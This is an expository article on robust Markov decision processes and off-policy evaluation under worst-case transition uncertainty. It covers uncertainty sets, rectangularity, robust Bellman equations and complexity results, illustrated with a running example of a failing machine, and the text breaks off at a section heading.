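# Robust Markov decision processes and off-policy evaluation under worst-case changes to the environment

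## Valuing a policy when the environment may differ from the data

A robust Markov decision process models repeated decisions in an environment whose probabilities the decision-maker does not fully know. It uses a set of possible environments instead of a single one, and the value of a policy, or way of choosing actions, is the worst result it would produce in any of them. Robust off-policy evaluation estimates that worst result from records of past decisions, which were usually made under a different policy. The subject began in operations research and is now also part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with decisions in sequence. Most of the intended uses are in fields such as medicine, education, finance and robotics, where trying out a bad policy on real people or equipment would be dangerous or expensive.

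### Policies and their values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and a transition kernel. At each step, the decision-maker takes an action a in the current state s and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The transition kernel P is the table of all these probabilities. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π sets the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s.

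Later rewards count for less than early ones. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

$$V(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

Grand-Clément (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that 1 − γ can also represent the chance that the process stops at each step.

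Adding up infinitely many terms is rarely necessary, because the value starting from one state depends in a simple way on the values of the states that may come next. This relation is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

$$v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the Q-function Q(s, a), which is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have exactly one solution. One way to find it is to start from any guess for v, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

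In a simple example, a machine either works or has failed permanently. The reward is 1 for each step it works and 0 once it has failed. A working machine keeps working for another step with probability 0.9, and the discount factor γ is also 0.9. The only action is to run the machine, so there is only one policy. A failed machine has value 0, so the Bellman equation for the value V of a working machine is V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.263. Repeated substitution from a guess of 0 gives 1, 1.81, 2.47 and so on, converging to the same value.

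### The worst-case value

Anyone who knows P can calculate a value this way, but in practice there is often only a dataset collected under a different policy. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses data collected under one policy, the behaviour policy, to estimate the value of another, the target policy. Ordinary OPE corrects for the difference between the two policies but assumes that the kernel at deployment will be the one that generated the data.

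Robust OPE drops that assumption. The kernel behind the data, or the best estimate of it, becomes the nominal kernel P, and around it the analyst draws an uncertainty set 𝒰 of kernels that might turn out to be the real one. The worst-case value of the policy is

$$\inf_{U\in\mathcal{U}}V(\pi,U),$$

the lowest value that the policy can have over the set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game against nature, an opponent who picks the probabilities so as to make the reward as small as possible. In the basic version of the game the decision-maker commits to a policy, and the adversary then picks one kernel and keeps it for good. Nobody has to believe that the environment really is hostile. The adversary is a device for finding a number below which the value cannot fall, provided that the true kernel lies in the set.

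For the machine, suppose the adversary may raise the probability of failure to at most twice its nominal level, from 0.1 to 0.2. More failures always mean less reward, so the adversary chooses 0.2. The machine then survives each step with probability 0.8, and its worst-case value is 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.571. With many states and actions, the worst choice is rarely this obvious, and the difficulty of finding it depends mainly on whether the adversary may choose separately for each state (a property called rectangularity).

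The bounds on a policy's value depend heavily on the uncertainty set. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2024) lets the adversary multiply or divide each transition probability by a factor of up to Λ, and leaves the choice of Λ to the practitioner. With Λ = 2, the machine's probability of failure can range from 0.05 to 0.2, and its value correspondingly from 6.897 down to 3.571. With Λ = 5, the lowest value drops to 1.818. It is therefore often more useful to calculate how large a change would reverse a decision. If the alternative to running this machine is worth 4, running it remains the better choice until the probability of failure passes one in six, about 1.67 times the nominal figure. An engineer can probably help judge whether an increase that large is likely.

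### Three reasons to doubt the kernel

The oldest reason to allow for a difference between the environment and the data is that transition probabilities estimated by counting are noisy when the sample is small. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, complained that practice at the time ignored these errors and treated the estimate as the truth, although the best policy can be quite sensitive to them. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use the observed history to build a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, then take the worst case over that region. This kind of uncertainty set shrinks as data accumulate.

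The environment may also change after the data are collected. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a treatment plan meant for hospital A when the only available records come from hospital B. The same problem arises when a robot controller trained in a simulator is used in the real world. Governments also design welfare programmes in one set of counties and run them in others, as Mandal (2026) notes in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*. In some settings, other agents react to the new policy, so deploying it changes the environment.

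Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a new policy may lead into situations that the dataset hardly covers even if the environment has not changed, and that an error in a fitted model does not show that the environment has changed. They list five things that can actually change: the starting states, what the decision-maker observes, how the chosen actions are carried out, the transition dynamics and the rewards. A worst case over transition kernels covers only the dynamics, so a policy that does well under it may still fail if, for example, a sensor degrades.

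Unobserved confounders are the remaining reason. A confounder is a variable that influenced both the past actions and their outcomes, and it is unobserved if it is missing from the records. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, stress that OPE estimates what would have happened under other decisions, so it matters whether a good outcome came from the action or from whatever prompted it. Clinicians, for instance, act on how a patient looks and what the patient says, little of which enters the electronic record.

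A variant of the machine shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the operators can also let the machine rest for a day, which carries no risk and earns nothing, and they listen to it before deciding. On half of all days, at random, it is quiet, and running it then carries a 5% risk of failure. On the other days it is noisy and the risk is 35%. The operators run it on every quiet day and on one noisy day in five, but they don't record the noise. One in six running days is therefore noisy, and the recorded failure rate is 10% per run. A policy of running the machine every day would meet noisy days half of the time and have a failure rate of 20%. Its value is 3.571, but an analyst with these records, however long they were, would calculate 5.263, even though the environment has not changed.

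### Why more data settle only part of the question

Of the three problems, only sampling error goes away as the dataset grows. A thousand times as many records from hospital B would still describe only hospital B, though very precisely. With confounding, Kallus and Zhou (2020) explain in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, the records are compatible with a range of policy values, and no analysis of them can identify the true one. They prove that, given a stated limit on how strongly the confounder may have affected past actions, their estimates converge to the two ends of that range as confounded data accumulate.

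A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, while a worst-case bound accounts for possible changes in the environment. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a confidence interval as a range, computed from the data, that contains the policy's value with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The probability is over random samples of the data, and the value is the one under the kernel that produced them. The interval narrows around that value roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. A worst-case bound covers a range of kernels, so it would still lie below the nominal value even if the analyst knew the nominal kernel perfectly.

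The machine makes the difference easy to see. Suppose that one in ten of the recorded working steps ended in a failure, that there is no confounding, and that the adversary may double whatever the true probability of failure is. The usual normal approximation for a proportion then gives these 95% intervals:

| Recorded working steps | Value under the nominal kernel | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
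| 100 | 4.12 to 7.30 | 2.59 to 5.74 |
| 10,000 | 5.12 to 5.41 | 3.44 to 3.71 |
| No limit | 5.263 | 3.571 |

With 100 recorded steps, sampling uncertainty matters as much as the adversary. With 10,000 it is small, and nearly all of the remaining doubt is about whether the future will resemble the past. The lower end of the ordinary interval cannot replace the worst-case value, because even with 100 recorded steps it is 4.12, well above 3.571, and it rises with more data. It is also unsafe to quote 3.571 as an estimate from 100 recorded steps, since the true worst-case value could easily be below 3. A cautious analyst would use the lower end of the last column, which allows for both sampling uncertainty and changes in the environment.

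The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a rule of thumb that a narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value is a sign that deployment is safe. This is reasonable when the environment is stable and the records are complete. Otherwise, a large dataset can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong value.

Some of the literature blurs this distinction because the worst-case value over an uncertainty set is a lower confidence limit when the set is itself a confidence region. The figure of 4.12 in the table is such a limit, calculated at the highest failure probability that is plausible given the 100 records. The minimisation is the same in both uses, but the sets come from different sources. If the set represents sampling error, its size can be estimated statistically. If it represents future change or confounding, the analyst has to justify its size from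 knowledge of the field, and the result is only as good as that justification.

### Data from the target policy itself

Ordinary evaluation is easy when the target policy produced the data, because averaging the rewards it earned is enough. Bennett and colleagues point out that this average does not give the worst-case value. The data come from the right policy but were generated under the nominal kernel, and the same policy would spend its time in different states under the worst-case kernel.

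In the machine example, with each step weighted by its discount, a working machine accounts for 52.6% of the total weight under the nominal kernel and 35.7% under the worst-case kernel. To make the nominal records match the worst case, an analyst would have to count each working step about 0.68 times and each failed step about 1.36 times. These weights are density ratios, which the analyst has to estimate even though the policy never changed. This does little harm for the machine, since there is nothing more to learn about a failed machine. In a hospital, the corresponding state might be a rare complication with its own treatments and outcomes. The worst-case value could depend largely on what happens to patients with that complication, but the target policy's records contain only a handful of them.

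### Origins and the ten cases

Researchers have studied uncertainty about the kernel for almost as long as the model itself. Silver (1963) wrote an MIT technical report on it, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to Satia and Lave (1973), *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, which treated the problem as a game, with algorithms for the most pessimistic and most optimistic kernels, and also took a Bayesian approach. Iyengar objected that this early work did not explain where the set of kernels should come from, and that solving the robust problem took at least ten times as much computation as solving the ordinary one. Two 2005 papers addressed these problems, the published version of Iyengar's article and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain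 Transition Matrices*. Both started from errors in estimated probabilities. Iyengar's robust dynamic programming used sets that an analyst can build from historical data and that require only modest extra computation. Most of this literature's work on changed environments and confounded records came later.

Ten cases cover the ground from computation to use:

- robust dynamic programming, where the nominal kernel is known;
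- problems in which one unknown quantity affects many states at once, and finding the worst case can become intractable;
- confidence intervals for a policy's value when the environment stays the same;
- problems with a single decision, in which the population changes;
- sepsis treatment, with records that omit a cause of the doctors' decisions;
- the estimator of Bennett and colleagues, which attaches confidence intervals to worst-case bounds;
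- the number of samples that worst-case evaluation needs;
- rules that replace a policy only when the new one is no worse;
- limits on harm that must hold even in the worst case;
- a benchmark that tests policies in deliberately altered simulators.

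## Computing the worst case when the nominal model is known

Once the nominal kernel P and the uncertainty set are known, finding a policy's worst-case value is a purely computational problem. Most uncertainty sets contain infinitely many kernels, so they can't be checked one by one. Robust dynamic programming, the method of the 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui, splits the search into small problems, one for each state or each state-action pair. The answer is exact if the uncertainty set is rectangular.

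### Rectangular sets

A kernel is a table with one row for each state and action, and each row is a probability distribution over next states. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if the adversary picks every row separately, each from a set of its own. It is s-rectangular if the adversary picks separately for each state, though the rows for different actions in the same state may depend on each other:

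$$\mathcal U=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal U_{sa}\quad\text{(sa-rectangular)},\qquad \mathcal U=\prod_{s}\mathcal U_{s}\quad\text{(s-rectangular)}$$

Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular. By Grand-Clément's test, a set is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every kernel formed by taking the rows for some states from one of its kernels and the rows for the remaining states from another.

The machine from the previous section, which earns 1 per working step and fails with nominal probability 0.1, illustrates the difference between sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. Suppose it has a low gear and a high gear with the same nominal risk, and the policy chooses between them with equal probability at every step. If the adversary may raise the risk in each gear to 0.2, the set is sa-rectangular. In the worst case, the machine fails with probability 0.2 in either gear, and its value is 3.571.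 If the adversary may instead add a total of only 0.1 to the risks in the two gears, the set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular. However the adversary divides this extra risk, the average probability of failure is 0.15, and the worst-case value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.85) = 4.255.

Neither kind of set can represent links between states, as when a bad batch of oil raises the risk of failure for both new and worn machines. Such links can make the worst case intractable to compute, as the next section explains.

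Grand-Clément writes that in 1973 Satia and Lave were already using what are now called sa-rectangular sets. The name "s-rectangular" comes from Wiesemann and colleagues.

### The robust Bellman equation

For a fixed kernel U, let T_U stand for the right-hand side of the ordinary Bellman equation, viewed as a rule that turns one guess v into the next. The robust rule T takes the lowest result over the uncertainty set, separately in each state:

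$$(Tv)(s)=\min_{U\in\mathcal U}\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}U(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

If the set is sa-rectangular, the adversary can minimise for each action on its own, and the minimum moves inside the sum:

$$(Tv)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{u\in\mathcal U_{sa}}\sum_{s'}u(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

The robust Bellman equation for a fixed policy is v = Tv. (The uncertainty set has to be closed, so that the minimum exists.)

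Like the ordinary rule, T is a γ-contraction, meaning that if two guesses v and w differ by at most d in any state, Tv and Tw differ by at most γd. To prove this, let U be the kernel that gives the lowest result for w in state s, so that (T_U w)(s) = (Tw)(s). The adversary could also use U against v, so (Tv)(s) ≤ (T_U v)(s). T_U v and T_U w differ only by γ times an average of the differences between v and w, and so by at most γd. Hence (Tv)(s) ≤ (Tw)(s) + γd, and exchanging v and w gives the other direction. The robust equation therefore has exactly one solution, v̲, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, 66 rounds reduce the initial error at least a thousandfold.

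It remains to show that v̲ is the worst-case value. Let v^U be the value of the policy under any kernel U in the set. Since T takes a minimum over all kernels in the set, T v^U ≤ T_U v^U = v^U. T is monotone, so applying it repeatedly to v^U gives a sequence that never rises and that converges to v̲. Therefore v̲ ≤ v^U in every state.

Combining the rows that achieve the minimum at v̲ in each state gives a kernel that attains v̲. If the set is rectangular, this kernel belongs to it. Its ordinary Bellman equation has v̲ as its solution, so the policy's value under this kernel is v̲ from every starting state.

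Only this last step requires rectangularity. For other sets, v̲ is still a valid lower bound, but it can be too pessimistic because the assembled kernel may lie outside the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that s- and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which equations of this kind are exact for all rewards. If rewards depend only on the present state and action, as they do here, some other sets also work, but each gives the same values as some rectangular set.

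### The adversary's own decision problem

Once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP with the same states. In state s, the adversary's action is to choose rows from 𝒰_s, and its reward is the decision-maker's reward with the sign reversed. Grand-Clément shows that values in this adversarial MDP are the negatives of the policy's values, so any method for solving ordinary MDPs can evaluate a policy in the worst case.

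One such method is policy iteration. It starts from some kernel, solves the linear equations for the policy's value under it, finds the worst rows against those values, and repeats until the rows stop changing. Suppose the adversary can double the machine's risk of failure. The value under the nominal kernel is 5.263. The worst row against that value has failure probability 0.2, which lowers the value to 3.571. The worst row against the new value is the same, so the calculation stops after solving for two kernels. Repeated substitution from a guess of 0 gives 1, 1.72, then 2.24, and takes much longer to get close.

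All of this also holds when the uncertainty set is not convex, for example when it is a list of three candidate distributions for each row. Allowing mixtures of the three would not lower the value, because the expected value of a mixture is never below that of its worst component. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the best case.

### An adversary who changes the kernel at every step

So far the adversary has chosen one kernel and kept it. If the set is rectangular and the policy depends only on the current state, the adversary can do no more damage by choosing a new kernel from the set at every step, even in reaction to what has happened so far.

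An adversary who changes the kernel over time can't lower the value further than one who keeps a single kernel. To see why, suppose the process stops after n steps and adds a final reward equal to v̲ of the state it has reached. At the last step, no permitted row can bring the value below v̲ of the current state, because v̲ solves the equation that minimizes over those rows. The same argument applies to each earlier step, so the total is at least v̲ of the starting state for any sequence of kernels. The final reward contributes at most γ to the power n times a constant, which vanishes as n grows, so the bound also holds without it. A single kernel achieves this bound. Grand-Clément and colleagues extend this equivalence to some sets that are not rectangular.

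The worst-case value therefore also applies to a hospital whose patients change from month to month, as long as every month's kernel lies in the set. The drawback is that an analyst who is sure the kernel will stay constant cannot use that knowledge to get a less pessimistic value.

The argument has two limits. First, it depends on what the adversary sees before choosing. In the two-gear example with 0.1 of extra risk to share, an adversary who sees the coin toss first can put all of the extra risk on the gear in use, lowering the value from 4.255 back to 3.571. Using an s-rectangular set means assuming that the adversary cannot do this. Second, the policy must ignore the past, because a policy that learns from experience can do better against a fixed kernel than against one that keeps changing.

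### Finding the worst next step

The remaining step is to solve the minimisation inside the robust Bellman equation. For one state and action, let p be the nominal row, u the adversary's row and v the current estimate of the next states' values. The adversary chooses u from the uncertainty set to minimise the average of v under u, and the solution depends on the shape of that set.

In a contamination set, the next state comes from p with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution of the adversary's choice with probability ε. The adversary naturally puts all of its share on the worst state:

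$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb E_p[v]+\varepsilon\min_{s'}v(s')$$

For the machine with ε = 0.1, the probability of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the value is 1/(1 − 0.729) = 3.690.

A total variation set lets the adversary move up to σ of probability from any states to any others. Its best choice is to move probability from the most valuable states to the least valuable one. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, write the solution as a running total. If the next states are listed from least to most valuable, the worst-case probability of landing in one of the first k is the nominal probability plus σ, capped at 1. With σ = 0.1, the machine survives a step with probability 0.8. This is slightly less than under contamination of 0.1, because contamination takes probability from all outcomes in proportion,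 including failures, rather than only from the working state.

The χ² set limits the sum of (u − p)²/p over the next states to at most ρ. As long as the set is small enough that no probability reaches zero, the minimum is

$$\mathbb E_p[v]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_p(v)},$$

so the adversary's gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the next state's value. For larger sets the minimum is

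$$\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\sqrt{1+\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_p\big[(\eta-v)_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of u from p is the sum of u ln(u/p). If it may not exceed ρ, the adversary has to trade low values against divergence. Putting a price λ on each unit of divergence turns this into an unconstrained problem, whose solution multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−v/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Substituting that solution leaves a search over a single number:

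$$\min_{u}\ \mathbb E_u[v]=\sup_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\ln\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-v/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

This is the dual formula. For the machine with ρ = 0.0444, the best λ is about 4.40, which multiplies the odds of failure by 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4. The probability of survival is again 0.8.

Both the χ² and Kullback-Leibler formulas are special cases of a general one. Chávez and Li (2026), in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*, state it for costs. For rewards, if the set limits the nominal average of φ(u/p) to at most ρ, where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0, the minimum is

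$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \mu}\Big\{\mu-\lambda\rho-\mathbb E_p\big[(\lambda\phi)^{*}(\mu-v)\big]\Big\},$$

where the star denotes the convex conjugate, (λφ)\*(y) = sup over t of ty − λφ(t). However many next states there are, the search is over only two numbers.

### Bounded density ratios and CVaR

The remaining set limits how far the adversary may multiply or divide each probability:

$$\frac1\Lambda\le\frac{u(s')}{p(s')}\le\Lambda$$

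Its solution uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst given fraction of outcomes. The derivation takes only a few lines. Every permitted u contains at least 1/Λ of each nominal probability, so we can set that part aside and write

$$u=\frac1\Lambda\,p+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)q.$$

The remainder q is itself a probability distribution. Since u is at most Λp, q can be at most

$$\frac{\Lambda-1/\Lambda}{1-1/\Lambda}\,p=(1+\Lambda)\,p,$$

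and any distribution q within this limit gives a permitted u. The adversary has no control over the first part. For the second part, it should make the worst outcomes as likely as the limit allows, which is 1 + Λ times their nominal probability. It runs out of probability when it has covered the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of the nominal outcomes. The average of v under q is then the mean of exactly that fraction, so

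$$\min_u\mathbb E_u[v]=\frac1\Lambda\,\mathbb E_p[v]+\Big(1-\frac1\Lambda\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/(1+\Lambda)}(v),$$

with

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(v)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_p\big[(\eta-v)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For the machine with Λ = 2, the relevant fraction is the worst third of outcomes. It contains all the failures, which have probability 0.1, and survivals with probability 0.233, so the machine survives in 70% of that third. The worst-case probability of survival is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, and the value is 3.571. With Λ = 4, the relevant fraction is the worst fifth, half of which are failures. The worst-case probability of survival is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the value is 2.174.

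In both cases the result is the same as multiplying the probability of failure by Λ. This shortcut works only up to Λ = 9. At Λ = 10 it would make failure certain and give a value of 1, but the adversary must leave survival at least a tenth of its nominal probability, or 0.09, so the correct value is 1.088.

Both terms of the formula are averages under the nominal kernel, so an analyst can estimate them from nominal data alone. The CVaR is computed separately at each step and applies to the next state's value, not to the total reward. Chávez and Li explain that the CVaR of the total reward generally has no Bellman equation unless the state also records the cost or reward accumulated so far.

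### Why radii are not comparable

We can choose the sizes of all five sets so that the machine survives a step with probability 0.8. The table lists these sizes and shows the effect of using the same sizes for a more reliable machine, whose nominal probability of failure is 1%.

| Set and size | Worst-case value, 10% nominal failure | Worst-case value, 1% nominal failure |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 5.263 | 9.174 |
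| Density ratio, Λ = 2 | 3.571 | 8.475 |
| χ², ρ = 0.111 | 3.571 | 7.202 |
| Kullback-Leibler, ρ = 0.0444 | 3.571 | 6.818 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 3.571 | 5.025 |
| Contamination, ε = 0.111 | 3.571 | 4.808 |

The worst cases under the five sets agree for one machine and differ widely for the other. A density ratio bound of 2 can raise a 1% risk to 2%, while a total variation radius of 0.1 can raise it to 11%. A radius of 0.1 is therefore meaningful only for a specified set, and radii chosen to give matching worst cases in one state do not give matching ones in the next.

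The sets also differ in whether the adversary can send the process to a state that the nominal kernel never reaches. Contamination and total variation allow this, while the other three sets require a nominal probability of zero to stay zero. The density ratio is therefore a reasonable choice when the concern is that known complications will become more common, but a poor one when the concern is a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

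### Choosing a policy

The same recursion can search for the policy with the best worst-case value. For an sa-rectangular set, the equation becomes

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{u\in\mathcal U_{sa}}\sum_{s'}u(s')\,v(s')\Big]$$

An early application routed aircraft around storms, modelling the weather as a Markov chain whose transition probabilities were known only to lie in a convex set. A much simplified example shows how planning for the worst case can change a decision. Suppose a storm on the direct route has a 0.3 probability of still being there when the aircraft arrives. If it is, the flight loses 40 minutes. A detour always adds 15 minutes. Under the nominal forecast, the direct route is better, with an expected delay of 12 minutes. If the adversary can multiply the storm's probability by 1.5, that delay rises to 18 minutes and the detour is better. The two routes are equally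 good at a factor of 1.25.

With an sa-rectangular set, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state. With an s-rectangular set, the best policy may have to randomise. In the two-gear example, if the policy always uses the same gear, the adversary puts all of the extra risk on that gear and the value is 3.571. The coin toss guarantees 4.255. Grand-Clément adds that if an s-rectangular set is not convex, the best policy may even have to depend on earlier states and actions.

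### Running time

Each round of the robust recursion takes little more computation than a round of the ordinary one. For total variation sets, and for interval sets, which put a lower and an upper limit on each probability, the next states need sorting only once per round. Zhong and Ye's method then finds the worst row for each state and action in a number of steps proportional to the number of states. Density-ratio and contamination sets are interval sets, so the same method applies to them. Kullback-Leibler sets need a search over λ for each row. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) reported that their algorithm for such sets had the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman recursion.

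Repeated substitution only approaches the exact answer. A method for computing it is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, however many digits the probabilities have. For total variation and interval sets, the worst row depends only on the order of the next states' values. Zhong and Ye use this to bound the number of rounds that policy iteration needs to evaluate a deterministic policy exactly. With S states (at least two), the bound is (2S − 3)T + 2 rounds, where T is the smallest whole number such that γ^T < (1 − γ)/2. T is 29 for γ = 0.9 and 528 for γ = 0.99. Policy iteration took two rounds for the machine, so the bound can be far above the number a particular problem needs.

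For finding an optimal policy, let A be the total number of state-action pairs. The number of steps then grows at most in proportion to the following expressions:

| Uncertainty set | Bound on arithmetic steps |
|---|---|
| Total variation and interval sets | (A − S + 1)(S⁴ + AS) |
| Weighted total variation and Wasserstein sets | (A − S + 1)(S⁷ + AS log(2 + S)) |

A Wasserstein set limits how much probability the adversary can move and how far, given distances between states. These bounds hold for sa-rectangular sets with known rewards, rational inputs and a discount factor that stays fixed as the problem grows. For total variation, they improve on a bound that Asadi and colleagues published earlier in 2026, in which S appeared to the sixth power.

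### Linear programs

Ordinary MDPs can be written exactly as linear programs, which maximise a linear function under linear constraints and can be solved with widely available software. It was less clear whether robust MDPs could be written this way. A given deterministic policy can be evaluated with a linear program of moderate size, which Zhong and Ye credit to Suilen and Pérez (2026). Finding the best policy is harder because the natural formulations either multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values or need a separate set of constraints for every combination of actions.

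Zhong and Ye solve this by writing an entire run of policy iteration as one linear program. Its variables include the values and the policy at every round, and its objective weights earlier rounds so heavily that gains in later rounds cannot make up for an error in an earlier one. The optimal solutions give the exact robust value and every optimal stationary policy. The uncertainty set must be sa-rectangular and defined by linear constraints with rational coefficients. The rewards may also be uncertain. The size of the program grows in proportion to A × N × T, where N measures the length of the problem's description. The result does not cover Kullback-Leibler and χ² sets because their boundaries are curved.

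For a fixed discount factor, this whole class of problems has a strongly polynomial algorithm if and only if linear programming does. Smale put the linear programming question on his 1998 list of mathematical problems for the next century. Zhong and Ye's construction would turn a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs into one for these robust MDPs. They also prove that a strongly polynomial algorithm for just the robust MDPs with one state, one action and an uncertain reward would give one for linear programs in general.

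The condition that the discount factor γ stays fixed is hard to remove. T can grow exponentially with the number of digits in γ. Zhong and Ye show that a linear program that was quick to construct and stayed small for every γ would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, a class of two-player games on graphs. No polynomial-time algorithm for these games was known as of October 2026.

For s-rectangular sets, a linear program with rational coefficients cannot always give the exact answer. Zhong and Ye construct an example with three states, γ = 1/2 and rational inputs in which the best worst-case value from one state is 2 − √2, and the only optimal policy takes one of its two actions there with probability √2 − 1. The irrational numbers come from optimising over randomised policies. If the policy is given and its probabilities are rational, the worst-case value is also rational,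 because the adversary can always choose a corner of the uncertainty set.

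## When one unknown quantity affects many states

A single unknown quantity often affects what happens in several states. A drug that is weaker than expected is weaker at every stage of the disease, and a slippery road lengthens a car's braking distance at every speed. A rectangular set omits these links, so the adversary may make the drug weak at one stage and strong at the next. The resulting bound is valid but may be much more pessimistic than the true worst case.

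### Two states with opposite worst cases

The following example is adapted from Grand-Clément. A patient is equally likely to be frail or sturdy, and only one decision counts (γ = 0): whether to give the patient a drug. The drug acts strongly with an unknown probability p, anywhere from 0 to 1. The reward depends on the state, the action and what happens next. Treating a frail patient earns 1 if the drug acts weakly and 0 if it acts strongly, while leaving one untreated earns −1. Treating a sturdy patient earns 1 if the drug acts strongly and −1 if it acts weakly, while leaving one untreated earns 0.

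Suppose the policy treats every frail patient and tosses a coin for each sturdy one. Its value is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever p is. A stronger drug does exactly as much harm among the frail as good among the sturdy.

With a rectangular set, the adversary can choose p = 1 for frail patients and p = 0 for sturdy ones. The first half of the sum becomes 0 and the second becomes −1/4, so the bound is −0.25 instead of 0.25. The rectangular set also leads to a worse policy. The best policy under it never treats sturdy patients and guarantees only 0 under either set, while the coin toss guarantees 0.25 if p is the same for everyone.

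### When the rectangular bound is exact

The gap arises because the two states have different worst values of p. If a bad batch of oil raises the risk of failure for both new and worn machines, the same oil is worst in both states. The kernel the adversary assembles state by state then belongs to the linked set, so the rectangular bound is exact. An analyst can check for this after solving the rectangular problem by seeing whether a single value of the shared quantity produces the worst rows in all states.

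The same reasoning applies to r-rectangular sets, in which every row of the kernel is a known mixture of r unknown distributions, called factors. The adversary chooses each factor from a separate set, but many states may share a factor. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) evaluates a policy by giving the adversary a decision problem with only r states, one for each factor. If rewards depend only on the present state and action, the factor with the lowest average next-state value is the worst choice for every state that uses it. Because the same choice is worst for all of these states, the smallest rectangular set containing the r-rectangular one gives the same worst-case values. This is an instance of the earlier result by Grand-Clément and colleagues. The r-rectangular set may describe the uncertainty more faithfully than the rectangular one, but it cannot make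 the evaluation less pessimistic.

### Links that come from the data

States may also be linked when they have no physical cause in common. A confidence region based on the likelihood of a whole dataset adds up the disagreement between the kernel and the data over all states. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this for two states and one action:

$$\mu(s_1)\,D_1+\mu(s_2)\,D_2\le\rho.$$

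Here μ gives the weight of each state in the data, and D₁ and D₂ are the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the estimated and candidate rows. An adversary that uses up the limit in one state must stay at the estimate in the other. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) points out that regions of this type are inherently non-rectangular and generally not r-rectangular either.

Non-rectangular sets have a statistical advantage over rectangular ones. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that non-rectangular ellipsoids around the maximum likelihood estimate are asymptotically the smallest possible confidence sets for the kernel. A rectangular set with the same coverage has to be larger, so it constrains the kernel less tightly than the data allow.

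### Why exact evaluation is hard

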